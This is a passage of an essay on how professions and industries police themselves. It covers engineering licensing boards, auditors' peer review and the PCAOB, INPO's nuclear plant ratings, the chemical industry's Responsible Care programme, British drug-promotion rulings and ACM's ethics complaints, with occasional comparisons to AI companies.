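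The engineers argued that their profession customarily left the design of such connections to the fabricator. The court replied that custom could not override a statute that made the engineer who sealed the plans responsible for the whole project. It also held that the two men could be disciplined "whether or not any collapse subsequently occurred," because their breach was the unsafe design itself. A board that learns of a dangerous design can therefore act before it fails, though in this case the board acted only after the deaths.

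ASCE could discipline only Gillum, because Duncan was not a member. According to Hoke, the case was perhaps the first true test of the society's 1976 duty to hold public safety paramount. The Committee on Professional Conduct decided that Gillum's seal made him responsible for every part of the structural design, and it recommended expelling him. The Board of Direction instead suspended him for three years, finding him "vicariously responsible" for the tragedy but not guilty of gross negligence or unprofessional conduct. Missouri's commission, which heard far more testimony than a volunteer committee could have gathered, found him guilty of both.

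The revocation ended Gillum's right to practise in Missouri, but each state issues its own licences. Wisconsin had licensed him in 1978, and its board took up the Missouri revocation in a separate case, according to an order published by the Wisconsin Department of Regulation and Licensing.

### What licensing boards punish, and whom they cannot reach

Few licensing complaints resemble the Hyatt Regency case. In its *FY2025 Annual Report* (2025), the Alabama Board of Licensure for Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors sorts the complaints closed that year by the type of person or company accused.

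| Accused | Complaints closed | Ended in formal discipline |
|---|---|---|
| Unlicensed engineering companies | 21 | 17 |
| Licensed engineers | 6 | 3 |
| Licensed surveyors | 12 | 3 |
| All others | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 43 | 24 |

Of the 24 formal actions, 18 were against companies working without the required licence, 17 in engineering and one in surveying. Some of those companies may have done dangerous work, but the offence was lacking a licence. At most three of the 24 actions can have been for unsafe work by a licensed engineer. A board can prove unlicensed practice by checking its own register, much as ASCE could prove underbidding from a bid. Missouri, by contrast, needed a federal investigation and 27 days of hearings to prove gross negligence in the Kansas City case.

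Texas disciplines engineers for failing to report criminal convictions as well as for inadequate technical work. *Disciplinary & Administrative Actions* (Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors, 2026) lists an engineer who received a reprimand and had to take an ethics course because he had not told the board about a conviction within 30 days. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors (2025) listed an engineer from North Carolina who had certified inadequate design plans. Texas acted on the findings of another jurisdiction that had already disciplined him.

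Many engineers have no licence for a board to revoke. Many states have a licensing exemption for engineers in industry, often called the industrial exemption. Missouri's covered full-time employees of a manufacturer if their engineering related to the company's own products, and the Missouri court thought it would cover an engineer at a steel fabricator. Havens, the fabricator, had engineers capable of designing the walkway connections. If an unlicensed one had designed them badly, the board could have disciplined Gillum for the result but not the engineer who made the mistake.

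One defence of the exemption is that a manufacturer is legally liable for its products and has its own reasons to test them, whereas a building's owner relies heavily on an outside engineer's seal. These incentives protect customers less well when a defect is hard to trace or the company decides that fixing it would cost too much. The engineer who told IEEE's hotline about a misplaced valve in an infant respirator probably worked under such an exemption. Most software engineers also work without a licence. The expected penalty from a licensing board is zero for unlicensed engineers, however much a licence is worth to others.

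### The accountants' private oversight board

Auditors had a stricter system of self-regulation than engineers, and it bound firms as well as individuals, which makes it a closer comparison for AI companies. Every American company that sells shares to the public must have an independent firm audit its accounts each year. In the 1970s, scandals over foreign bribes and the bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad led Congress to consider regulating auditors directly. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants instead offered a programme in which each participating firm would have another accounting firm examine its quality controls every three years. An independent Public Oversight Board would monitor these peer reviews.

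Charles Bowsher, the oversight board's last chairman, told a Senate committee in 2002 that critics had seen the dangers from the start. John Burton, a former chief accountant of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), had warned in 1978 that people would probably see peer review as "mutual back scratching."

By 2001 the programme covered about 1,200 firms, which audited some 17,000 public companies, according to the Public Oversight Board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002). The programme did not have to wait for complaints, because peer reviews took place on a schedule and firms had to report any lawsuit alleging a deficient audit of a public company within 30 days. A committee then looked into the lawsuit.

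The system was much weaker at the later steps. The committee did not meet the people who had done the audit, only occasionally read their working papers, and could not compel anyone to testify. Proceedings against individual auditors were deferred until the litigation ended, often for several years. From 2001, a firm had to remove the partner, bar them from public-company audits or supervise them more closely in the meantime. Between 1979 and March 2002, the committee's concerns led the institute to open 96 ethics cases against senior audit staff. The programme more often required firms to improve their procedures or accept extra supervision. It expelled one firm, in December 2001, for failing to carry out agreed remedies.

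The firms also paid for the oversight board through their dues. In December 1999 the SEC's chief accountant, Lynn Turner, asked the board to check whether audit firms were obeying the independence rules, which restrict auditors' financial ties to the companies they audit. The board agreed. Two weeks later the SEC announced that an internal investigation at PricewaterhouseCoopers had found more than 8,000 violations of these rules.

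On 3 May 2000, David Brumbeloe, the director of the accountants' programme, told the oversight board in a letter that the programme would not pay any invoice for the independence reviews until all the parties had agreed that the reviews would take place and what they would involve (Brumbeloe, 2000). Turner later recalled, in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Lynn Turner on Legislation That Would Eliminate the PCAOB*, that the firms had withheld all the board's funding, but the letter covers only the money for these reviews. Consulting Magazine's *Auditor Independence* (2008) reports that PricewaterhouseCoopers' chief executive, James Schiro, publicly opposed the decision and offered to pay his firm's share.

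The condition gave the firms a veto over an investigation of themselves. The Journal of Accountancy, the profession's own magazine, described the dispute as being about scope, and a body paying for an inquiry can reasonably want to know its scope. But later events make it hard to believe that the firms objected only to the scope. In June 2000 the five largest firms agreed with the SEC to more limited reviews. The oversight board asked them for documents in July 2001 and still did not have them in mid-January 2002, and it never carried out the reviews.

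Peer review failed more visibly at the same time. In 2001 Deloitte & Touche was finishing a review of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron. Less than a week before the closing meeting, Enron announced that it would correct four years of its audited accounts. Deloitte extended its review to other audits by Andersen's Houston office and to Andersen's policies on the kinds of transactions that Enron had misreported. It did not examine the Enron audits, because the programme's standards typically excluded audits that were the subject of a lawsuit. The oversight board's staff spent about 700 hours supervising the review and agreed with Deloitte's decision to give Andersen a clean report.

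A clean report was an opinion on a firm's quality controls and gave no assurance about any single audit, so Deloitte's conclusion did not directly contradict what emerged about Enron. The exclusion was the bigger problem because it removed the audits most likely to reveal a serious weakness, just as ASCE's policy of waiting for the courts delays its most serious cases. The largest firms also reviewed one another, so each had some reason to be lenient. They were not always lenient. Ernst & Young criticised McGladrey & Pullen's controls in a qualified report that same year, though the audits at fault did not involve public companies.

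In January 2002 the SEC's chairman proposed a new regulator after private talks with the accountants' institute and the largest firms. The oversight board, which had asked to take part but was left out, voted unanimously to disband. Bowsher, a former Andersen partner, told the Senate that the profession's discipline was slow and its sanctions had not been meaningful. He said only a body established by an act of Congress could replace that system.

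### What the law changed in 2002

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act later that year and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). A firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a public company. The PCAOB inspects firms every year if they audit more than 100 public companies, and at least once every three years otherwise, and it must publish a report on each inspection. It can require a registered firm to hand over working papers and require the firm's staff to testify, and it can suspend or bar those who refuse. It can also fine firms and individuals. Public companies and brokers fund the PCAOB through compulsory fees, so audit firms can no longer stop an inquiry by refusing to pay for it.

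In both professions the law repaired some of the steps between a breach and a sanction, but it did not repair the same ones.

| Step | Engineering licences | Company auditors since 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | Little changed | Inspectors look for faults on a schedule |
| Someone complains | Usually still needed, though one state can act on another's findings | Not needed |
| Jurisdiction | Anyone who needs a licence, but not exempt employees | Every firm that audits a public company |
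| Evidence | Boards can demand documents and testimony | The PCAOB can demand both from registered firms |
| Decision | Public officials apply a statute | Members appointed by the SEC decide |
| Size of the loss | The right to practise in that state | Fines, or the right to audit public companies |

We can estimate the effect of inspection on the first step. Suppose 5 percent of a large firm's audits are seriously deficient and inspectors pick 64 at random. The chance that they find at least one deficient audit is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96 percent. Inspectors choose mainly by risk, so the true chance is probably higher. But they look at only a sample, so a partner with one deficient audit could still easily escape, which makes inspection much better at catching careless firms than individual partners.

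Under the Act, the PCAOB may publish the section of an inspection report on weaknesses in a firm's quality controls only if the firm fails to fix them within 12 months (PCAOB, 2026). In September 2026 it released additional parts of two earlier reports for this reason (PCAOB, 2026). The rule gives firms a deadline, but it also keeps investors from learning about the weaknesses during that time.

### The PCAOB's penalties and its critics

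The PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51, and its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). The fines were still the third-highest annual total in the board's history, according to Thomson Reuters' *Audit enforcement actions fall sharply in 2025* (2026). Nearly all of them came before 22 July, when Erica Williams left as chair after the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins, removed her. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board PCAOB Enforcement Activity* (2026) counts 28 cases over audit work before she left, with $17.3 million in fines. The acting chair finalised five such cases in the rest of the year, with about $0.3 million in fines. The number of cases per day fell by almost 80 percent. Williams may have hurried some cases through before leaving,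 which would exaggerate the drop, but that probably doesn't explain all of it because the drop is so large.

Critics had been complaining about the PCAOB's priorities and cost for some time. The PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*, a dissent published on the board's website, classed about 27 percent of the board's enforcement orders from January 2022 to March 2025 as "traffic violations," such as failures to file required reports. These orders produced only 6 percent of the fines. As in Alabama, enforcement tended to focus on easily proved offences, although the PCAOB's fines were mainly for more serious matters.

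The Cato Institute's *Reforming PCAOB* objects that fees on more than 8,400 companies give the board "essentially unlimited funding." The PCAOB's budget rose by 40 percent between 2022 and 2025. Cato contrasts this with industry bodies whose members pay for their own regulation and so have a reason to restrain spending. The accountants blocked the independence reviews in 2000 by restraining spending in the same way. The old oversight board's charter initially capped its funding at $5.2 million, about one-seventieth of the PCAOB's 2026 budget before adjusting for inflation.

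Cato also considers the SEC's power to approve the PCAOB's budget ineffective. That may have been true until 2025. Since then, the SEC has used this power to cut the 2026 budget by 9.4 percent to $362 million, the fees by 18.4 percent, and the chair's pay by 52 percent, CFO Dive reports. It also replaced four of the board's five members, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. In 2025, the House passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that part.

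Demetrios Logothetis took office as chair of the PCAOB in February 2026. By June he was planning to revamp inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*), and in August the board was preparing to close its office representing investors (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). The board has not given up on enforcement, and in November it reorganised its enforcement division into five specialised units (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*).

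### Whether the audits improved

The PCAOB published its 2025 inspection results for the six largest firms in August 2026. The usual measure is the percentage of inspected audits in which the firm gathered too little evidence to support its opinion. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the rates for three years.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
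|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Inspectors deliberately pick risky audits, so these figures are not estimates for all audits. A company's accounts can also be correct even if its audit was deficient. Results were much worse for brokerage audits. Inspectors found faults in 66 percent of those they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

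George Kramer, a lawyer who worked for the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that the four largest firms improved so much in one year. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he calculates that the earlier trend would have given a combined rate of 14 to 17 percent, and that the odds of so large a fall by chance were about 1 in 14,000. He also notes that the PCAOB dated all four reports the same day in the previous year but spread them over nine weeks in 2026, with Ernst & Young's last. Firms can contest a draft report before the board and then ask the SEC to review it. Kramer suspects that some of them got findings removed, most probably by the board. Logothetis and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work at Ernst & Young, and neither agency has announced whether they stayed out of the firm's case.

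Kramer admits that this is speculation. His statistics make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't show whether audits improved, inspectors became more lenient, or less risky audits were selected for inspection. Ernst & Young credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) also describes meaningful progress. The timing gives the firms some support too. According to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, the acting chair reported better preliminary results before the new board members arrived, so at least part of the improvement came before they could have influenced the final reports.

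The Act keeps draft findings secret, so the PCAOB could not easily clear up the matter. The firms' clients can ask to see what changed between draft and final reports, and Congress could probably demand the same information. Later restatements will provide a further test. If companies whose audits were covered by the 2025 inspections have to restate their accounts about as often as companies did before, the fall in deficiencies will look more like leniency than better auditing.

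## Industry bodies that inspect and penalise member companies, from 1979

American audit firms can no longer rely on one another to check their audits of public companies, but several other industries still police themselves through private, company-funded bodies. These bodies' rules bind whole companies, as AI companies' commitments do. This section covers nuclear power and chemicals in the United States and prescription medicines in Britain.

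### Nuclear power: private ratings backed by a regulator

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because the utilities believed that a serious accident at any one plant could ruin them all. Each therefore had a reason to care how the others ran their reactors.

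INPO regularly sends a team to each plant to watch the staff at work, without waiting for a complaint. The team presents its findings to the utility's top executives at an exit meeting. INPO also rates the plant, and in the 1980s the worst rating was 5. It shows the ratings to the chief executives of the other utilities but not to the public, so the head of a badly run plant has to face his peers. A poor rating can also raise a utility's insurance costs. INPO has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down.

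Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, shows the strengths and limits of this system. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out three years of warnings about the plant in a confidential letter. John Austin (1988), president of the Philadelphia Electric Company, which ran the plant, sent the letter to the NRC. INPO's inspectors first reported declining performance in December 1984 and told the company's top two executives that managers were unwilling to confront poor work. They returned early, in December 1985, and gave the plant a rating of 5. Pate then wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low," and in April 1986 he met him privately in Philadelphia about an incident in which operators had mishandled the control rods.

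The regulator, the NRC, was worried too. In June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 for violations caused by operators' errors. INPO inspected the plant again in October, found some improvement and raised the rating to 4. The NRC's chairman met the company's chief executive in November, and on 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on shift.

INPO's inspectors had not discovered the sleeping. The NRC heard about it from General Electric engineers whom the utility had hired in late 1986 to make the control room more professional. The engineers had first told the utility's managers, without success. Pate later had to argue with the utility's chief operating officer before INPO could see the interviews the utility had conducted about the scandal. According to those interviews, everyone in the control room had been asleep on one occasion, and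 operators had played video games and held rubber band fights.

INPO had identified the underlying problem, weak supervision, more than two years before the shutdown. But operators are unlikely to fall asleep in front of a visiting inspection team, and only their coworkers saw how they normally behaved. A complaint was necessary even in an industry with regular inspections.

Private pressure from other executives also had little effect on this company. INPO gave the plant another rating of 5 in September 1987, after it had been shut for almost six months. At the exit meeting in October, the chief executive asked the inspectors why they were telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

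In January 1988 Pate wrote to a committee of the company's board of directors. He called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and complained that the company had punished staff at the plant but apparently nobody at headquarters. He also asked the company to send his letter to the NRC, the plant's co-owners and the company's insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. The insurer already required, as a condition of cover, that it receive every INPO evaluation of the company's reactors. Austin resigned on 3 February, about three weeks after the letter. INPO's pressure was only part of the reason, because the NRC had kept the plant closed for ten months and the company needed the NRC's approval to restart it.

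Rees concluded that INPO had been highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. But he also noted, as King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, that INPO had few companies to oversee, that government regulation limited competition between them, and that the NRC was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet." INPO had twice revealed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, and in one of those cases the NRC inspected the plant itself and ordered a shutdown. Because the NRC supervised the same plants throughout, it is hard to say how much safer INPO made them. Peach Bottom can't show this either, because it is one of the industry's worst cases.

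### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted the Responsible Care programme and made it a condition of membership.

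A trade association takes a risk when it imposes such a code, because companies can benefit from its lobbying without joining. Jennifer Nash observes that associations have adopted environmental codes only in industries that the public and government consider unsafe, untrustworthy or unable to control themselves.

Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets for reducing pollution. King and Lenox note that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive, which nobody outside the company had to check.

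The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so. It had begun offering help to companies that were making slow progress, which one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." Antitrust law gave it a reason to be careful about punishing members, as ASCE had learned when it punished its own members for competing on price.

King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked anyway. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The rest were the comparison group.

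A pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another, so the researchers weighted each by its toxicity:

E = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ

Here E is a facility's total weighted emissions in a year, e is the number of pounds of each chemical it released, and w is that chemical's weight. The weight is one divided by the smallest spill, in pounds, that a company must report to the government. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

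The researchers then estimated how much a facility of the same size in the same sector would emit that year, and measured how far the actual figure was above or below the estimate. If a factory emitted 130 units when the estimate was 100, its excess was 30. If the excess fell to 20 the next year, the factory had improved relative to others like it. With this method, a large dye works doesn't look worse than a small soap factory just because of its size or products. The researchers also standardised these differences and averaged them across each company's facilities.

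Members did not improve faster than non-members. In the study's basic models, they improved significantly more slowly. The difference was no longer significant in a fixed-effects model, which removes lasting differences between companies by comparing each company with itself. But that model's estimate of the effect of membership is based only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore good evidence against a large benefit from membership and weaker evidence that membership made companies worse.

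The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period and improved faster after 1990 than before. Non-members accounted for the acceleration, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have led campaigners and the public to focus on companies outside it. If so, the programme reduced pollution, but mostly among non-members. Some other cause that affected non-members more could also explain the difference.

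Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. The study did not measure worker accidents or how well companies prepared for emergencies, which the codes also covered. The programme, which began after Bhopal, could in principle have prevented a disaster without changing routine emissions.

In *Policing Pollution*, an Australian study, Neil Cunningham (1994) had already identified collective action problems in the Responsible Care programme and argued for a more effective way to regulate the industry.

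The association later brought in outside checks. When Lenox presented further research in 2002, the programme's representative replied in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and a compulsory security programme now had third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report crediting his and Lenox's work with helping Responsible Care "achieve its promise."

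That credit is for influencing the programme's design and does not show that members' emissions fell. An auditor who certifies a management system confirms that the company follows its procedures, which may still let it choose its own targets. The best test would repeat the 2000 comparison with data from before and after certification became compulsory. It would have to follow companies that left as well as those that stayed. If the worst polluters quit to avoid the auditors, members' average emissions would fall even if no factory became cleaner.

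### Medicines: published rulings and small charges

British drug companies publish far more about their breaches than chemical companies or nuclear utilities do. Their trade association, the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), has had a code on promoting medicines since 1958, and in 1993 it set up the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA) to enforce it. The PMCPA is a division of the ABPI but handles cases independently. The government's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces the law on advertising medicines but routinely declines to investigate possible breaches that the PMCPA is already looking into.

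Anyone can complain to the PMCPA. A company that objects to a rival's promotion must first try to settle the dispute with the rival. If it then complains and loses, it has to pay a charge itself. A panel of at least two PMCPA staff members rules on each case, and the complainant has to prove the breach on the balance of probabilities. Either side can appeal to a board on which independent members outnumber industry executives. Unlike ASCE, the PMCPA publishes a report on every completed case, including the company's name.

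As with underbidding in engineering, competitors have a motive to complain. *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion in the United Kingdom* (Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari, 2015), which compared Britain and Sweden from 2004 to 2012, found that companies brought 26 percent of the British complaints. In 2025 they brought only nine of the 100 complaints that went forward, according to PMCPA's *Annual Report 2025*. Companies may be settling more of their disputes privately, which leaves no public record, or they may be reluctant to complain because their own advertising might not withstand a complaint in return.

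The PMCPA was also supposed to look for breaches itself, but only two of the 933 British complaints in those nine years came from its own monitoring. In Sweden, where companies have to send copies of their advertising to the industry's examiner, monitoring produced 430 of 916. So an industry body can look for breaches itself if companies have to show it what they are doing. But monitoring did not make Swedish companies obey their code. The number of breaches fell by 23 percent over the period while the number of items submitted fell by 41 percent, so breaches per item rose by about 30 percent, although the examiner may have become better at finding them.

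#### Charges and repeat breaches

In 2025 a member company paid £5,000 for each matter in breach if it accepted the ruling, or £13,000 if it appealed and lost. The PMCPA says in its report that these charges "are not fines". They help pay for the complaints system, along with an annual levy on members.

Zetterqvist and colleagues calculated that British companies together paid an average of €765,000 a year between 2009 and 2012, or about 0.005 percent of their sales (roughly €51 per €1 million). In the United States, where the government sues companies with the help of whistleblowers, drug companies paid about 0.8 percent of their prescription sales over nearly the same period, more than 150 times the British rate. Most sales involve no breach, so comparing the British charges with total sales makes them look especially small, but they were also small per case. Companies paid about €6.3 million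 over the nine years for 597 cases in breach, or around €10,600 each. A misleading campaign for a successful drug could easily earn more.

*Pharmaceutical Industry Off-label Promotion and Self-regulation* (Vilhelmsson, Davis and Mulinari, 2016) examined rulings on companies that had promoted drugs for uses the regulator had not approved. Almost half of the 43 companies that broke the code did so more than once, and about a quarter did so at least three times, according to Medical Xpress (2016).

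Mulinari, Pashley and Ozieranski (2025) later studied 1,776 complaints from 2004 to 2021. The PMCPA sanctioned 159 companies, of which 96 broke its code in more than one year and ten did so in at least 14 of the 18 years, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Delayed rulings on drug company marketing code breaches ‘untenable’ for patient health*.

Large companies run many promotions, so some of this repetition is to be expected. If a company runs 200 promotions a year and each has an independent 1 percent chance of leading to a breach ruling, the company has an 87 percent chance of at least one such ruling a year. Broken promises are a better sign that the charges are too low. A company that loses a case has to promise to stop the activity and take all possible steps to avoid a similar breach. Between 2004 and 2012 the PMCPA ruled 38 times that a company had broken such a promise.

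Slow rulings make the charges deter even less, because a company can keep benefiting from a misleading promotion until it loses the case. The University of Bath reports that the average case took about three months in 2004 and almost nine months for complaints made in 2021. Complaints made in 2023 took about 60 weeks. The PMCPA has since hired more staff, cut its backlog from 155 cases to 81 during 2025, and brought the average down to 52 weeks for complaints made in 2024.

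Companies do better on appeal than the people who complain about them. For complaints received from 2022 to 2024, companies succeeded against 46 of the 81 rulings they appealed, and complainants against 10 of 49. The appeal board may be somewhat sympathetic to the industry, but companies also have good reason to appeal only when they expect to win, because an unsuccessful appeal costs them an extra £8,000 for each matter.

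The PMCPA has treated publicity as its main sanction. It advertises serious breaches in medical and nursing journals, and the company in breach contributes £4,000 to the cost. Publicity can also be slow. The PMCPA's *Case ruled in breach of Clause 2* (2026) announced one ruling on 28 July, but the advertisement was not due to appear until December.

#### The suspension of Novo Nordisk

In 2021 the PMCPA began investigating Novo Nordisk for sponsoring a course that taught health professionals how to set up weight loss services. It found that the course was "clearly linked" to promoting the company's weight loss drug Saxenda, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Novo Nordisk suspended from ABPI membership for two years*. The head of Novo Nordisk's British business, Pinder Sahota, was also president of the ABPI. He resigned as president while the case was under way, according to Citeline's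 *ABPI President Steps Down Amid Novo Nordisk Code Of Practice Breach*.

In March 2023 the board of the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI) suspended Novo Nordisk's membership for two years. The ABPI said this was the eighth time in 40 years that its board had imposed such a severe sanction. Novo Nordisk lost its seat on the board and its access to the association's groups and briefings. It also had to undergo two more audits and report on its progress every quarter. It could still sell its medicines, and it remained subject to the code.

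The case shows that an industry body can punish a powerful member, but that doing so can take a long time. The PMCPA ruled against Novo Nordisk ten times over its marketing of Saxenda between 2019 and 2023. The extra scrutiny uncovered more breaches. Pharmaphorum's *Four drugmakers found to have breached ABPI code* reports that, during the suspension, the PMCPA found the company had failed to disclose about £7.8 million in payments, and that the company faced a public reprimand.

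The ABPI (2025) restored Novo Nordisk's membership in March 2025, citing "clear, significant, and sustained improvements." Yet the PMCPA found Novo Nordisk and other companies in serious breach on complaints received in 2024. The conduct may have happened earlier, so the finding does not show that the suspension failed, but it makes the ABPI's assessment look rather generous.

A company can also leave the system. The PMCPA's panel found 13 breaches by Theramex, which had failed for several years to provide up-to-date prescribing information for two of its products. The company admitted deeper failures in its internal processes. In January 2026, shortly before it was due to present a plan to fix them, it announced that it no longer accepted the PMCPA's authority. The PMCPA's *Public reprimand for Theramex HQ UK Ltd* (2026) criticised the decision and demanded an audit, but Theramex must accept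 the audit only if it asks to rejoin.

Theramex gained time but remained regulated, because the MHRA took over full responsibility for it. In August, PMCPA (2026) proposed that companies remain liable for breaches, and for the charges, on any complaint received before they leave. The ABPI's members would have to approve this at a general meeting, so the companies themselves will decide how easy it is to leave.

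### Why companies join and then do too little

Economists have a fairly simple explanation for much of this behaviour. A company pays the full cost of its own safety work but shares the benefit of a better reputation with the whole industry. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses three problems that can follow:

- Free riding means that a company enjoys the industry's better reputation without helping to earn it.
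- Moral hazard means that a company joins the programme and then makes less effort than it promised, because nobody can check.
- Adverse selection means that the programme attracts the companies with the most to hide.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a cleanup costs one company $1 million and improves the industry's reputation by an amount worth $5 million to its members combined. A company that receives 30 percent of the benefit gains $1.5 million, so it will pay for the cleanup without the threat of punishment. A company that receives 2 percent gains only $100,000, which leaves it $900,000 worse off after paying for the cleanup. It will do the work only if it expects to lose more than $900,000 by refusing. If the chance of punishment is one in ten, the penalty has to exceed $9 million.

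The example suggests why large companies often lead such programmes and why they need some power over smaller ones. In the chemical industry, companies with larger chemical operations, better-known names and a stronger focus on chemicals were more likely to belong to Responsible Care.

Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were also more likely to join. King and Lenox argue that membership can work as a "smoke screen" when outsiders cannot tell a careful company from a careless one. After an accident, a member can also claim that it followed accepted practice. The dirtiest companies gain the most from this protection because they have the most to fear from accidents and lawsuits, and a weak code requires little of them in return.

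The evidence that Responsible Care attracted poor performers is weaker than it first appears. The trade association made the programme compulsory for existing members, so most of the dirty members of 1990 had probably joined the association for other reasons, such as lobbying. Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 were not noticeably dirtier than existing members, and those that left were not noticeably cleaner. The study supports moral hazard better than adverse selection, since members made no faster progress after they promised to improve.

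A shared reputation can also give companies a reason to police one another. If the public blames every chemical company for Bhopal, each company benefits from preventing another disaster like it. But King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect its members' reputation by changing what people think, without changing what the members do. Fishermen who agree to limit their catch don't have this option, because they will run out of fish if they cheat.

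Concern for reputation can also make an industry body secretive, because publishing a breach embarrasses the offender and may also damage companies that behaved well. INPO avoids this by showing its ratings only to insiders, so customers and people living near the plants cannot see them. The PMCPA publishes breaches despite the embarrassment.

### Conditions for effective self-regulation

| | Nuclear power, 1980s | Chemicals, 1990s | British medicines |
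|---|---|---|---|
| Who looked for breaches | Regular inspection teams | The companies themselves | Mostly complainants |
| Who saw the results | Other chief executives and the insurer | The trade association | Anyone |
| Strongest pressure the industry used | A report to the company's board, insurer and regulator | Offers of help and pressure at meetings | Suspension of membership |
| Part played by a public authority | The NRC could close a plant | No authority enforced the code | The MHRA takes over if a company leaves |

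All three bodies depended on the industry they supervised, and none could stop a company from doing business. They relied on a company's fear of embarrassment in front of its peers or the public. Each industry also had large companies that would suffer if the public or the government lost patience with the industry. That was enough to get the bodies started, but the chemical industry's experience suggests it was not enough to change what members did.

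The biggest difference was whether companies faced anything stronger when embarrassment failed. Philadelphia Electric's executives ignored years of poor ratings, but they could not ignore an order to shut the plant. When Theramex withdrew from the PMCPA's oversight, it came under the MHRA's. A chemical company that neglected Responsible Care in the 1990s faced no comparable next step. King and Lenox therefore suggest that penalties may have to come from "informed outsiders", such as a regulator, an independent certifier, or journalists and campaigners with good data. An outsider is less likely to be lenient with a member or to use the rules against a competitor, but it can do little without access to the facts.

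King later added that successful programmes tend to have an outside threat, impartial checks on compliance, and a forum in which members can revise the rules. INPO came closest to meeting these conditions, but it also had fewer companies to oversee and an insurer that wanted to see its reports. Three cases are too few to show which of these advantages mattered most. No single one seems to have been enough, since inspectors missed the sleeping operators at Peach Bottom and publicity did not stop drug companies from breaking the code again.

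Nuclear utilities rarely competed for the same customers, and this may be the hardest condition to reproduce. A utility that spent more on safety did not lose business to one that spent less, and it had little to lose by sharing what it learned with the others. Chemical and drug companies do compete, as do the AI companies that some people would like to put under a body modelled on INPO. Competitors have more reason to report each other's breaches, but they also have more to gain from committing them.

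## Computing societies: few ethics cases, many publication cases

Computer scientists compete for space in the same journals and conferences, and they report one another fairly often. ACM, a computing society, has upheld more than 100 complaints about publication conduct since 2017. It receives only a handful of complaints a year under its ethics code, although the code covers everything its members do professionally. Volunteers in the same society handle both kinds of complaint, so we can learn more about what makes enforcement work by comparing them than by comparing two societies.

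### ACM's two records

ACM adopted its first code in 1966 and last revised it in 2018. Under the current code, the public good is "the paramount consideration", and members should avoid harm, be honest and respect privacy. They should also treat a violation as inconsistent with membership.

ACM received 5 to 10 complaints a year under its code after the 2018 revision, according to Communications of the ACM's *Disclosure Committee Report* (2023). Only 2 to 5 a year fell within the code's scope and came with enough evidence to investigate. A table in the same article gives 5 to 10 investigations a year, but this may be the number of complaints, repeated by mistake. ACM had about 100,000 members, so its complaint rate was similar to ASCE's in 2011, which was about 7 per 100,000 members.

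ACM's *Ethics and Plagiarism Update* has the newest figures for publication complaints. Each row covers the complaints ACM received in one fiscal year, including any it decided later.

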